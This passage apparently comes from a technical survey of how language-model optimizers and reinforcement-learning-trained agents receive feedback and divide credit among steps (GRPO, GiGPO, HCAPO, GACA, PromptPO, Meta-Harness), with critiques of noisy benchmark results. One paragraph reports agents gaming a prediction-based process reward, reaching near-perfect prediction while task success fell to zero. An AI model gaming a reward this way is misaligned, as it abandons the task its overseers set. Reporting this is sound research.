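Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed another measure to explain why reinforcement learning solves some tasks quickly and fails on others. It comes from a simple search procedure:

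1. From the current step, try every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the task ends. Do this $m$ times and average the total rewards.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, move forward one step and repeat.

With $A$ possible actions and $H$ steps, the procedure takes $H^2 A^k m$ steps of play. The effective horizon combines the depth of the search and the number of random runs in one exponent:

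$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

Here $m_k$ is the smallest number of random runs that lets the procedure find the best policy at least half the time. If there are three actions, and searching one step ahead with 81 random runs is the working method that takes the least computation, the effective horizon is $1 + \log_3 81 = 5$.

The effective horizon is short when every correct action earns an immediate reward. It is about as long as the task when only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, because random play almost never finds that sequence. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2.

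A short extract may not be enough even when the effective horizon is short. Suppose each correct action earns a reward, but the task delivers all the rewards at the end. The effective horizon stays short because the random runs continue to the end and include those rewards. But the planning window is now as long as the whole task, and an extract that stopped early would contain no rewards. The optimizer then needs the return of the complete run, even if it is shown only a few steps in detail.

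Laidlaw and colleagues compared the measures on 155 game-like tasks of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, it was always best to choose the action that led to the highest average reward under random play. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved 80 of those 104 tasks but only 15 of the other 51. The effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of training PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for the planning window.

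These tasks had no randomness and a limited set of actions, and calculating the measure required a complete table of each task's states. An engineer improving a language-model agent has no such table. The theory can explain why a short credit horizon works in one task and fails in another, but the engineer still has to find a good horizon by experiment.

### One step or hundreds in Atari

Nie and colleagues tried this with their game-playing programs on eight Atari games. In one condition Claude Sonnet 3.5 revised the program after every step, and in the other it received 25 to 400 steps before each revision. Both conditions started from the same program and allowed the same number of revisions. The team ran each condition five times per game.

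| Game | Longer credit horizon (steps) | Revisions | Total steps seen, one at a time | Total steps seen, longer horizon | Better condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 400 | 20 | 20 | 8,000 | Longer |
| Breakout | 300 | 30 | 30 | 9,000 | Longer |
| Space Invaders | 25 | 20 | 20 | 500 | Longer |
| Asterix | 100 | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | Longer |
| Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest | 100 | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | One step |

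Each condition won four games. The optimizer with the longer credit horizon also saw 25 to 400 times as much play, so in Pong it may have benefited from seeing what followed each move, or simply from seeing 8,000 steps instead of 20. Giving the other optimizer 400 unconnected steps per revision would have separated the two explanations.

The feedback also differed, because the optimizer received a message that depended on the score. The most encouraging message for Pong required 19 points, which a program cannot earn in a single step.

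The games in which one-step feedback did better are more surprising. In Freeway, programs revised using 30 steps in total outperformed programs revised using 3,000. Nie and colleagues suggest that such games benefit from more frequent updates, but both conditions had 30 updates. The optimizer may have needed little evidence, because the starting programs contained detailed comments and Claude had probably learned a good deal about Atari games in training. The comments for Pong, for example, included the positions of the walls and the rule for moving the paddle. If so, the extra steps may have made the feedback longer without adding much useful information.

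The finished programs were quick to produce but often weak. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, their median score was 44, compared with 108 for PPO. The language model took a median of 8 minutes to reach its best score and PPO took 219.

### How many runs to show

An optimizer given one run at a time may fit the policy to that run, so engineers often give it several. Nie and colleagues tested batches of one, three and five examples on eight sets of questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a difficult language benchmark. The optimizer revised a prompt and the code that extracted the answer, 15 times in each case. Single examples gave the best average accuracy on three sets, batches of three on three, and batches of five on two. The larger batches had the advantage of more evidence, since the optimizer went through the training data five times with batches of five and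 only once with single examples.

*Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results, for agents that work in many steps. Claude Opus 4.6 revised a playbook of instructions for a smaller agent. Using up to three failed runs per update instead of one raised the agent's success on AppWorld, a set of coding tasks, from 83.3 to 88.7 per cent. The same change lowered accuracy on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus from 37.3 to 31.3 per cent, possibly because the failures were so varied that fixing them required conflicting changes to the playbook. The test sets had only 168 and 150 tasks, so either difference could be due to chance.

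Adding a success may help more than adding another failure. In a separate test, Vassilyev and colleagues ran each task several times and, where possible, gave the optimizer a successful and a failed run of the same task. Both runs face the same difficulty, so differences between them point to the decisions that mattered. Pairing the runs raised AppWorld success from 83.3 to 86.3 per cent. The largest gain, from 62.7 to 77.8 per cent, was on a single-turn test of judging answers, which offers little evidence about long runs.

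### Varying the code, the batch and the horizon together

The code that the optimizer starts from also matters. Nie and colleagues had a model improve machine-learning programs for two public competitions, starting from code written as either one function or several. For predicting house prices, the best result from the single function beat 75.6 per cent of entries, compared with 54.6 per cent for several functions. In the other competition, starting with several functions did better, beating 86.6 per cent of entries compared with 72.7 per cent for the single function, although the two versions' average accuracies were almost identical.

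The team then varied all these choices on agents that work in a computer terminal. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used it to attempt tasks from the TBLite benchmark. The grid had two starting harnesses, three batch sizes and three credit horizons, with the horizons set as percentages of each trajectory. The table gives the share of 15 test tasks that each finished harness solved.

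| Starting harness | Runs per update | 10% of each run | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single file | 1 | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Single file | 5 | 0.467 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Single file | 35 | 0.600 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| Four modules | 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| Four modules | 5 | 0.533 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Four modules | 35 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.533 |

Nie and colleagues conclude that performance depends on all three choices and that the choices interact. With one run per update, for example, a longer extract (50 instead of 10 per cent) lowered the score of the single-file harness but raised that of the modular one. The best combination was different on a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the modular harness with five complete runs per update scored highest, at 0.400.

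This grid is too noisy to support such detailed conclusions. Haiku attempted each of the 15 tasks once, so a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.13. The fall from 0.533 to 0.467 is a difference of one task. If all 18 harnesses had a 53 per cent chance of solving each task, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with the actual 0.11, and at least one harness would reach 0.800 about 44 per cent of the time.

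Some of the differences between harnesses may still be real. All the harnesses were tested on the same 15 tasks, and if they would nearly always pass or nearly always fail some of those tasks, chance would produce a narrower spread than 0.13. But one run per task is not enough to identify which differences are real.

The paper measures sensitivity by starting from the best setting and changing one choice at a time. The score varied by 0.467 with the starting harness, 0.400 with the credit horizon and 0.333 with the batch size. These ranges are probably too large, because the highest of 18 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. The modular harness scored 0.600 before any optimization, and only two of the 18 optimized harnesses scored higher.

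### Dividing a fixed budget

A prompt has limited room, so showing more of each run means showing fewer runs. Nie and colleagues use a simple formula for the number of tokens, $C$, that an update needs:

$$C \approx c_{\text{code}} + B\,(c_{\text{task}} + L\,c_{\text{step}})$$

The current code takes up $c_{\text{code}}$ tokens, each task adds a fixed $c_{\text{task}}$ for its instructions and the like, and each recorded step adds $c_{\text{step}}$. The team estimates these counts from about ten trial runs. The ratio $\rho = c_{\text{task}}/c_{\text{step}}$ is the number of steps that use as many tokens as the fixed part of one task. It was about 12 on TBLite and 76 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks.

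Nie and colleagues tried three ways of filling 65,000 tokens on TBLite. The calculation below assumes, for illustration, that the code takes 1,000 tokens, each task 3,000 and each step 250, so $\rho$ is 12.

| Tasks | Steps per task | Calculation | Tokens | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31 | 1,000 + 6 × (3,000 + 7,750) | 65,500 | 0.626 |
| 13 | 8 | 1,000 + 13 × (3,000 + 2,000) | 66,000 | 0.441 |
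| 31 | 2 | 1,000 + 31 × (3,000 + 500) | 109,500 | 0.357 |

The version with 31 tasks does not fit the budget, and no other constant costs would fix this, because the versions with 6 and 13 tasks use the same number of tokens only if $\rho$ is about 12, while those with 13 and 31 tasks do so only if it is about 2. The DeepSWE versions have the same inconsistency. If the formula is right, the large batches used considerably more tokens than labeled, so the comparisons at a "fixed" budget are rough.

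The rule for choosing $L$ comes from experiment, not from theory. On TBLite, versions with 8 to 11 steps per task scored highest at three of the five budgets, and the team set the target at 8. Since 8 is two-thirds of 12, the rule for other benchmarks is

$$L^{*} \approx \tfrac{2}{3}\,\rho$$

For DeepSWE, two-thirds of 76 is about 51 steps. The scaling is plausible because when tasks have long instructions, each additional task takes up a lot of the prompt, so it makes sense to learn more from the tasks already there. At the target, the recorded steps take up 40 per cent of the space for each task.

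The target extract length does not depend on the token budget, so a larger budget makes room for more tasks rather than longer extracts. With the illustrative token counts, 65,000 tokens hold 13 tasks of 8 steps each, and 130,000 hold about 26.

### Does the rule carry over?

To test the rule on DeepSWE, Nie and colleagues compared three combinations of batch size and credit horizon at each of five budgets. The rule selected the combination closest to 51 steps.

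| Budget (tokens) | Rule's choice | Score | Best score of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 2 tasks, 56 steps | 0.229 | 0.237 |
| 100,000 | 4 tasks, 48 steps | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| 170,000 | 6 tasks, 56 steps | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 285,000 | 11 tasks, 52 steps | 0.216 | 0.224 |
| 480,000 | 19 tasks, 48 steps | 0.267 | 0.267 |

The paper's summary describes these choices as within 1 per cent of the best configuration tested. The rule was at most 0.8 percentage points behind the best of three options, but that gap was as much as 3.6 per cent of the score. On average, the rule fell short by 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for always taking the longest extracts and 3.1 for always taking the most tasks.

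Transfer in the other direction, from DeepSWE to TBLite, was less successful. The fraction calibrated on DeepSWE was 52/76, which again means about 8 steps on TBLite. At 65,000 tokens, extracts of that length scored 0.441, while 31-step extracts scored 0.626. The average shortfall over the five budgets was 0.038, still smaller than the shortfalls of 0.054 for the longest extracts and 0.082 for the largest batches.

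The rule picked the middle of the three credit horizons in nine of the ten comparisons. Always picking the middle horizon would have given average shortfalls of 0.003 on DeepSWE and 0.042 on TBLite, almost the same as the rule's. The experiment is therefore better evidence for avoiding extreme horizons than for the fraction two-thirds.

The scores are also noisy. The DeepSWE test has 53 tasks, and one attempt at each would give a standard error of about 0.06, far more than the gaps between most versions. The published scores are not multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the agents attempted the tasks more than once. Repeated attempts cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 53 tasks, though. The 0.626 that the rule missed is also the highest of 15 TBLite scores, so luck may have contributed to it.

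A larger budget did not help much either. On DeepSWE, using eight times as many tokens raised the score of the rule's choice from 0.229 to 0.267. An engineer might do better to spend that money testing the resulting harnesses more thoroughly.

### Summaries with the full return

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, avoid cutting runs short by showing the model a summary of each complete run. Their method, PromptPO, has five steps:

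1. Gemini 3 Pro receives code that describes the possible observations, actions and rewards, but not how the environment responds to actions.
2. It writes a function that summarises a trajectory, for example with the minimum, maximum and mean of quantities related to the reward.
3. It writes ten candidate policies as Python programs.
4. Software runs each policy for a full episode and reports the best one's returns and summary.
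5. The model writes a short comparison with earlier attempts and then proposes new policies. Its prompt keeps the best policy from every round.

The model never receives the individual steps. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that current models would struggle to reason over hundreds or thousands of them. Their insulin task requires a decision every five minutes for 20 days, or 5,760 steps. At 50 tokens a step, one run would take 288,000 tokens.

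PromptPO matched or beat the best of several reinforcement learning algorithms in 15 of 19 environments, and in 11 it needed less than a tenth as much interaction. The 15 include two grid worlds that neither approach solved, where the agent had to visit two particular cells in order before the goal gave a reward. Feedback from its own runs had not led the model to a solution, but it produced a nearly optimal policy once the researchers told it about the two cells.

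All four defeats came in MuJoCo, a physics simulator where the policy sets the torque on each joint of a simulated body. The model wrote simple controllers and adjusted their settings, which was not enough for tasks such as making a four-legged robot run. The summaries may have contributed to these failures, because an average over an episode does not show when a robot began to fall. But Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill did not compare summaries with raw steps, and they attribute the failures to the difficulty of fine-grained control.

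The successes don't show that summaries are sufficient either. In the grid worlds, the model found its best policy in the first round, before it received any feedback. In four robot-arm tasks, it needed only one or a few rounds of feedback. The model's prior knowledge and the chance to try ten programs at once probably explain much of the result.

### Selecting by component or by search

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a widely used prompt optimizer, shows a language model evidence about the particular prompt it is revising. It is designed for systems that combine several prompts, such as one that writes a search query and another that answers the question. GEPA revises one prompt at a time, in turn. It runs the system on a small random batch of training tasks, then gives the model that prompt's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with the score and any written feedback, such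 as an error message. It keeps the revision if the score on the same batch improves.

GEPA also keeps a pool of candidates and favours those that score best on many individual tasks. This determines which candidate it revises, not which steps the model sees. Across six benchmarks, GEPA beat a reinforcement learning method by an average of 6 percentage points while using far fewer runs.

Selecting by component does little to shorten the record for an agent that uses the same prompt at every step, because that component's record is the whole trajectory. When Vassilyev and colleagues applied GEPA to AppWorld with a small optimization budget, in three of four comparisons the agent did worse than it had with its original instructions. Agrawal and colleagues tested mostly shorter tasks, so their results may not carry over to long runs.

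Another option is to give the optimizer access to everything. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) stores the code, scores and full trajectories of all earlier candidates as files. The optimizer is a coding agent, Claude Code, which can search the files by keyword and chooses which to open. A single evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens, so the agent has to be selective. In a search for better terminal harnesses, it read a median of 82 files before each proposal. Of the files it read, 40 per cent were records of runs and 41 per cent earlier code.

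In a text-classification task, Lee and colleagues also varied what the optimizer could read. The harnesses it proposed had a median accuracy of 34.6 per cent when it could read only code and scores, 34.9 per cent with summaries added and 50.0 per cent with the full records. This is the most direct evidence that summaries can lose information an optimizer needs. However, text classification produced the least text of the paper's three kinds of task, so the result may not hold for very long runs.

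The Terminal-Bench 2.0 results are less informative because the team searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, and the gain amounts to one or two of them. The best harness solved 76.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 74.7 per cent for the harness it was based on.

The agent's notes from that search show how seeing several attempts can help. Its first two proposals each fixed a different suspected bug, and both lowered the score. The agent noticed that both had also changed the prompt, and that the new wording led the terminal agent to delete files it still needed. When one of the fixes was tested with the original prompt, most of the drop in score disappeared. With a record of only one attempt, the agent would have found it harder to separate the effect of the fix from that of the new wording.

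Vassilyev and colleagues warn that an optimizer wastes effort on noise when it reasons over entire trajectories instead of the critical decisions. This is compatible with the benefit of full records, since Claude Code searches them and doesn't have to read them from end to end. But a search works best when the agent already suspects what went wrong. Searching for error messages will find a crash, but not a price that seemed sensible on day 3 and had driven away the shop's regular customers by day 11.

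## Dividing credit among steps in reinforcement learning

A language model that rewrites a pricing rule can read the accounts and form a theory about what went wrong on day 3. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the weights of the model that acts, and it needs a number for each step to determine how strongly training encourages or discourages that step's action. The most common method for language models gives every step of a run the same number.

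### One reward for the whole run

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times.
2. Each run receives a reward at the end, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training software subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu_R$ from each run's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_R$.
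4. Training makes everything the model wrote in a run more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The result of the third step is the run's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

If four runs have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful run gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each failed run gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

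GRPO treats every step in a failed run as a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each of 50 steps right 95 per cent of the time, and a single error makes the run fail. A failed run contains about 47 correct steps on average, and GRPO discourages all of them.

This error averages out over enough runs, because correct steps also appear in successful runs. But the number of runs needed grows with the horizon. Suppose a task's return is the sum of $T$ independent contributions, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A step that contributes +1 gets an average advantage of $1/\sqrt{T}$, while the advantage of a single run varies by about 1. The average is two standard errors above zero after roughly $4T$ runs containing that step, or 40 runs for a 10-step task and 400 for a 100-step task.

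In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) estimates that the signal per action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang says that no universal multiplier exists. The second claim is safer, because a step that decides the whole result keeps a strong signal however long the run is.

A long task can also leave GRPO with nothing to compare, because all the advantages are zero when every run in a group fails. For the agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right, all eight runs in a group have the same result about 2 per cent of the time on a 10-step task, 53 per cent on a 50-step task and 95 per cent on a 100-step task.

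*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) warns that the variance of the return that follows an action can grow exponentially with the horizon. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so here the growth has to be relative to the mean reward, which is the success rate $p$. The variance divided by the squared mean is $(1-p)/p$, which is 0.7 for this agent at 10 steps and 168 at 100.

### Horizon length as a cause of unstable training

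Long tasks usually differ from short ones in other ways too, so a failure to learn them might have nothing to do with length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that share the same decision rules and reasoning structure and differ only in how many actions they require. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable. They attribute this to the difficulty of both finding successful runs and assigning credit. Since longer tasks make both harder, a better division of credit can probably fix only part of the problem.

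*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two remedies that reduce the number of decisions, which worked on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. One lets the agent combine several actions into one, and the other divides the goal into subgoals. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of filling three Sudoku cells in a single turn, which would reduce 45 decisions to 15. A subgoal might be completing one 3×3 block, with its own reward.

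Models trained on shorter versions of a task also performed better on longer ones. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve some with 45, but models did not generalise to puzzles that required a new solving technique. Subgoals also have to be checkable. A program can verify a Sudoku block, but verifying that a search query was a good idea is much harder.

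### The advantage of a single step

What training needs is the advantage of each step. It compares the expected return after an action with the expected return before the agent chose it:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q$ and $V$ have the same meaning as in fitted-Q evaluation, but here $\pi$ is the policy in training.

Suppose an agent has to find a mug. Half the time it goes to the kitchen and then succeeds in 70 per cent of runs, and half the time it goes to the bedroom and then succeeds in 10 per cent. Its chance of success before the choice is 40 per cent, so going to the kitchen has an advantage of +0.3 and going to the bedroom has an advantage of −0.3. Going to the kitchen still has an advantage of +0.3 in a run that later fails. The return in that run is 0, which is 0.4 below the starting value, so the later steps and bad luck together account for −0.7.

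An advantage includes delayed effects. In the shop, each of policy B's ten high-price days earns 2 more than a day under policy A. If each of those days causes a tenth of the later loss of 80, its advantage relative to A is $2 - 8 = -6$, and over ten days this adds up to the difference of 60 between the two totals. MONA ignores later rewards by design, while the methods below are meant to trace them to the steps that caused them.

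The direct way to measure an advantage is to return to a state, try an action and finish the run many times. VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, does this for written reasoning, where software can restart the model from any point in the text. The method is slow for agents because resetting an environment can take seconds to minutes. Assessing one 50-step run with eight continuations from each step would require 400 partial runs. At one minute per reset, the resets alone would take nearly seven hours.

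Records of past runs are not a complete substitute. Zhang proves that text histories may not be enough to determine even whether a step's credit is positive or negative. For example, a website might have a hidden setting that is on half the time. The agent always presses button A when the setting is on and button B when it is off, and it always succeeds. In one possible case, A works under both settings and B works only when the setting is off. In another, B works under both settings and A works only when the setting is on. A is the better button in the first case and B in the second, but the records are identical.

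Most methods therefore use an approximation. Zhang's survey covers 69 works from January 2024 to July 2026, 40 of which concern agents or a mix of agents and pure reasoning. It sorts them by the unit that receives credit (a token, a segment of text, a step or a whole agent) and by how they calculate that credit. The calculation may use repeated runs, a learned value function, a language model's judgement, game theory or information theory.

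### Comparing runs that pass through the same state

GiGPO, short for group-in-group policy optimization, keeps GRPO's comparison of whole runs and adds a second comparison between steps. It looks for moments when different runs received the same observation, then compares what each run earned from there on. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the step advantage as

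$$A^{S}_t = \frac{\hat g_t - \mu_{\mathcal G}}{\sigma_{\mathcal G}}$$

where $\hat g_t$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end, and $\mu_{\mathcal G}$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal G}$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps with that observation. GiGPO adds a fixed multiple of this number to the run's advantage.

In the mug example, suppose runs 1 and 2 go to the kitchen, runs 3 and 4 go to the bedroom, and only run 1 succeeds. Comparing the two kitchen runs gives run 1's next step an advantage of +1 and run 2's an advantage of −1. Both bedroom runs fail, so their next steps get 0, which is sensible because neither run did worse than the other from there.

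At the first choice, however, all four runs start in the same place, so the step comparison repeats the GRPO numbers, and run 2's good decision to enter the kitchen gets −0.58 again. GiGPO improves the comparison group but still scores each step by how one run happened to end. If failure earns 0 and there are no other rewards, no step of a failed run can score above its group's average, so its advantage is at most zero.

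GiGPO needs no extra runs or additional model, but it assumes that identical observations come from identical situations. Murphy's identical doors in a maze are a counterexample. GiGPO also needs observations to recur, which happens often in a small simulated house but less often on the open web.

### Reassessing steps once the outcome is known

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the outcome itself as evidence about each step. Their method, HCAPO, starts from the hindsight ratio, which is the probability of an action given that the run succeeded, divided by its ordinary probability. By Bayes' rule,

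$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{P(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

The agent looking for a mug chooses the kitchen in 50 per cent of all runs but in 87.5 per cent of successful ones. The ratio is 1.75, which equals the success rate after choosing the kitchen (0.7) divided by the overall success rate (0.4). With exact probabilities, one could therefore use hindsight to calculate the step's advantage.

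HCAPO estimates the hindsight probability of each action the model took by adding the successful outcome to the prompt and calculating the probability the model then assigns to that action. It divides each hindsight probability by the average over the run, limits the result to a fixed range and multiplies it by the discounted return. It then standardises the product and adds a multiple of it to the GRPO advantage.

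One weakness of HCAPO is that it divides each action's hindsight probability by the run's average, when it should divide by the same action's probability without hindsight. Suppose a run has only two steps. The routine action has a probability of 0.9 with or without hindsight, and the crucial one rises from 0.3 to 0.6, so the true ratios are 1 and 2. The average hindsight probability is 0.75, so HCAPO's ratios before any sharpening are 1.2 and 0.8, which wrongly ranks the routine action higher. Tan and colleagues cancel negative hindsight scores in successful runs, so the crucial step would at least not lose credit.

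Hindsight also cannot separate a failed run's good steps from its bad ones if failure earns nothing, because HCAPO multiplies the ratio by a return of zero. The method needs no new runs or separate critic, but the model has to process every step again with the outcome in its prompt.

### Mixing credit for runs and steps

A run's advantage is crude, and a step comparison may rest on only two or three runs. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes GACA, which takes GiGPO's two numbers and varies their weights from step to step:

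$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^{E} + \lambda_t\,A^{S}_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

$A^E$ is the run's advantage. The score $c_t$ measures how surprising the model's response was relative to the other steps in the run, using the average negative log-probability of its tokens. When the surprise is average, $c_t = 1$ and the step comparison gets 75 per cent of the weight. At twice the average, it gets all the weight. At average surprise, a bedroom step with a run advantage of −0.58 and a step advantage of 0 has a combined advantage of −0.14.

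The assumption is that surprising responses mark decisions that matter. When a model is unsure which action to take, its choice may well affect the result, but unusual wording can also make a response surprising. The paper tested the assumption by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with different weights.

| How the two kinds of credit combine | Success on ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|
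| Run comparison only | 85.9 |
| Step comparison only | 84.6 |
| Equal weights | 93.1 |
| 75 per cent on the step comparison | 92.4 |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among steps | 88.5 |
| GACA | 96.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from using both comparisons. Adapting the weights adds 3.8 points to the best fixed mixture, or about five of the 128 test tasks. The shuffled version is a useful control because it uses the same kind of weights in the wrong places. But it scored about 4 points below a fixed weight of 75 per cent, which is close to the average shuffled weight. Either shuffled weights hurt performance, or results vary by several points between training runs.

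### How much the benchmark gains show

All three methods have results for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on ALFWorld and WebShop.

| Method | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, original results | 90.8 | 75.2 |
| GiGPO, updated software | 95.6 | 77.8 |
| HCAPO | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| HCAPO, with credit spread over neighbouring steps | 96.9 | – |
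| GACA | 98.2 | 83.6 |

Dividing credit more finely than GRPO does seems to help, since every method that does so beat GRPO by at least 13 points on ALFWorld and 7 on WebShop. The ranking of the newer methods is much less certain, because GiGPO's ALFWorld score rose by almost 5 points between the two sets of results, which is as large as some of the gaps between methods. The later WebShop figure also comes from runs of up to 30 steps instead of 15.

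GACA's figures come from one training run per model, and the paper takes the scores for competing methods from other publications. For the small ALFWorld model, the researchers tested every five updates and reported the best result. This made little difference, because the score was still 96.1 per cent at the end of training. The published margins of error cover repeated tests of one trained model, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs. Relying on a single run is common practice. In Zhang's audit of 27 papers on agents and multi-agent systems, only nine gave evidence from repeated training runs.

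GACA's calculations take only 0.09 seconds of an update that lasts about 372 seconds. Other methods need more computation, which could instead be used for more runs while keeping GRPO's crude credit. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares these two options, and suspects that finer credit becomes the better use of computation as runs get longer.

### Learned process rewards

A process reward is a score for an intermediate step. Instead of calculating it from the runs in one group, a trainer can teach a second model to predict it. AgentPRM, as Zhang describes it, learns the value of each state by temporal-difference learning:

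$$V_{\text{new}}(s_t) = (1-\alpha)\,V(s_t) + \alpha\,\bigl(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

The update moves the old prediction part of the way towards a better-informed one made a step later, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, and $\alpha$ sets how far. Suppose the critic predicts a 40 per cent chance of success before the agent enters the kitchen and 70 per cent afterwards. With no immediate reward and no discounting, the difference of 0.3 is an estimate of the step's advantage. The method combines this difference with those at later steps to reduce the effect of errors in any one prediction.

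AgentPRM does not have to restart the environment from every step. Zhang reports that it needed about an eighth as much data as a process reward model trained on repeated continuations, but this does not establish a gain over GRPO. The critic's predictions also have to be right, because an error about late states spreads back to earlier ones, as in fitted-Q evaluation. A critic as large as the agent adds a lot to the memory needed for training.

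The critic can also go out of date as the agent improves. *Self‑evolving LLM Agents with In‑distribution Optimization* (2026) therefore learns a critic in every round of training and uses it to label steps for the policy.

Step scores can add up to the right total and still be wrong. The method in *ARCO* (2026) requires a run's step scores to sum to its final reward. For a successful four-step run with a reward of 1, the scores 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 satisfy this, and so do 0, 0, 0 and 1. In practice, the score of the final action separated successful runs from failed ones, but the scores of the searches before it barely did. In *SeekJudge* (2026), a judge scores each step of an agent that operates a computer, but the main training signal uses only the average of those scores, so it cannot give one step more credit than another.

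A badly chosen process reward can stop a policy from completing its task. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) rewarded agents on ALFWorld for correctly predicting their next observation, to try to improve their memory. This reward is easiest to earn in a place where nothing happens, because observations there are the easiest to predict. In every GRPO run, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, prediction accuracy approached 100 per cent, task success fell to zero and the agents used up all their steps.

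### Step scores from a language model

A language model may be able to judge a step without special training, because it already has general knowledge about kitchens and mugs. In retrospective in-context learning, a model receives the finished run and its result in the prompt and reassesses the earlier steps without any change to its weights. One way to turn its written feedback into numbers is to give the feedback to the policy and measure how the probability of each action changes. An action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and one whose probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1 scores −0.69.

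These scores are proportional to advantages, apart from a constant for each state, if the feedback changes the policy as ideal training would. But the feedback may be wrong, because a model that reads about a failure can easily find fault with a sensible step that was followed by bad luck. Zhang therefore treats such scores as proxies unless researchers have checked them against real alternatives from the same state.

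More information helps the judge. CriticSearch, a method for search agents, gives a fixed language model the whole run and the correct answer, then has it rate each search. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) gives a critic several other attempts at the same task, each with its reward. These attempts provide evidence about the right answer and how the agent is likely to continue, which the critic would otherwise have to work out itself. Unlike a purely prompted judge, this critic can also be trained. However, the extra attempts lengthen the prompt, and eight attempts of 30,000 tokens each would take up 240,000 tokens before the critic reached the run it had to assess.

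### Checking step scores without training

Researchers usually test a scoring method by training an agent with it. This takes a lot of compute, and a good result may owe more to the rest of the training set-up than to the scores. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) tests the scores directly by checking whether a method ranks actions in the same order as a strong policy's Q-values do. An action's Q-value is the return expected if the agent takes that action and the strong policy makes all the later decisions.

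The benchmark tests 21 methods from seven families in more than 1,200 experiments, using four environments and six open models. Simple prompting consistently agreed better with the reference values than recent methods from the literature. The field's more elaborate signals include a model's own confidence, self-distillation and the similarity of text embeddings. Methods from the same family tended to perform similarly, and the findings held across model sizes and environments. *SignalBench*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, reports the same pattern.

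This is a good reason to try a plain prompt before building anything complicated. It doesn't settle which method trains the best agent, because the right action for a strong policy can be wrong for an agent still in training. Suppose a shortcut succeeds 90 per cent of the time for the strong policy and 10 per cent for the agent in training, while a slower route succeeds 80 and 50 per cent of the time. QVal would give a lower score to a method that preferred the slower route, although that route is better for the agent in training. Scores can also be in the correct order but the wrong size, and their size affects how far each training update moves the policy.

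### Larger models and longer tasks

ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps, and the WebShop tests mostly allow 15. Zhang notes that researchers have generally evaluated credit assignment on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents often take 50 to 100 or more. The results for GiGPO, HCAPO and GACA above also come from models of at most 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about agents built on the largest models.

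Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, a report from Meta, trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to search for answers to hard questions. Self-Credit combines credit assignment with context management:

1. When the history gets too long, the agent summarises it and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence.
2. The training software matches similar turns across several runs on the same question, for example searches that found many of the same documents.
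3. In successful runs, cited turns get extra credit. They get more if at least two successful runs and no failed ones cite a matching turn, and lose the extra if a failed run cites one too.
4. In failed runs, a turn gets a stronger penalty if at least two failed runs and no successful ones cite a match.

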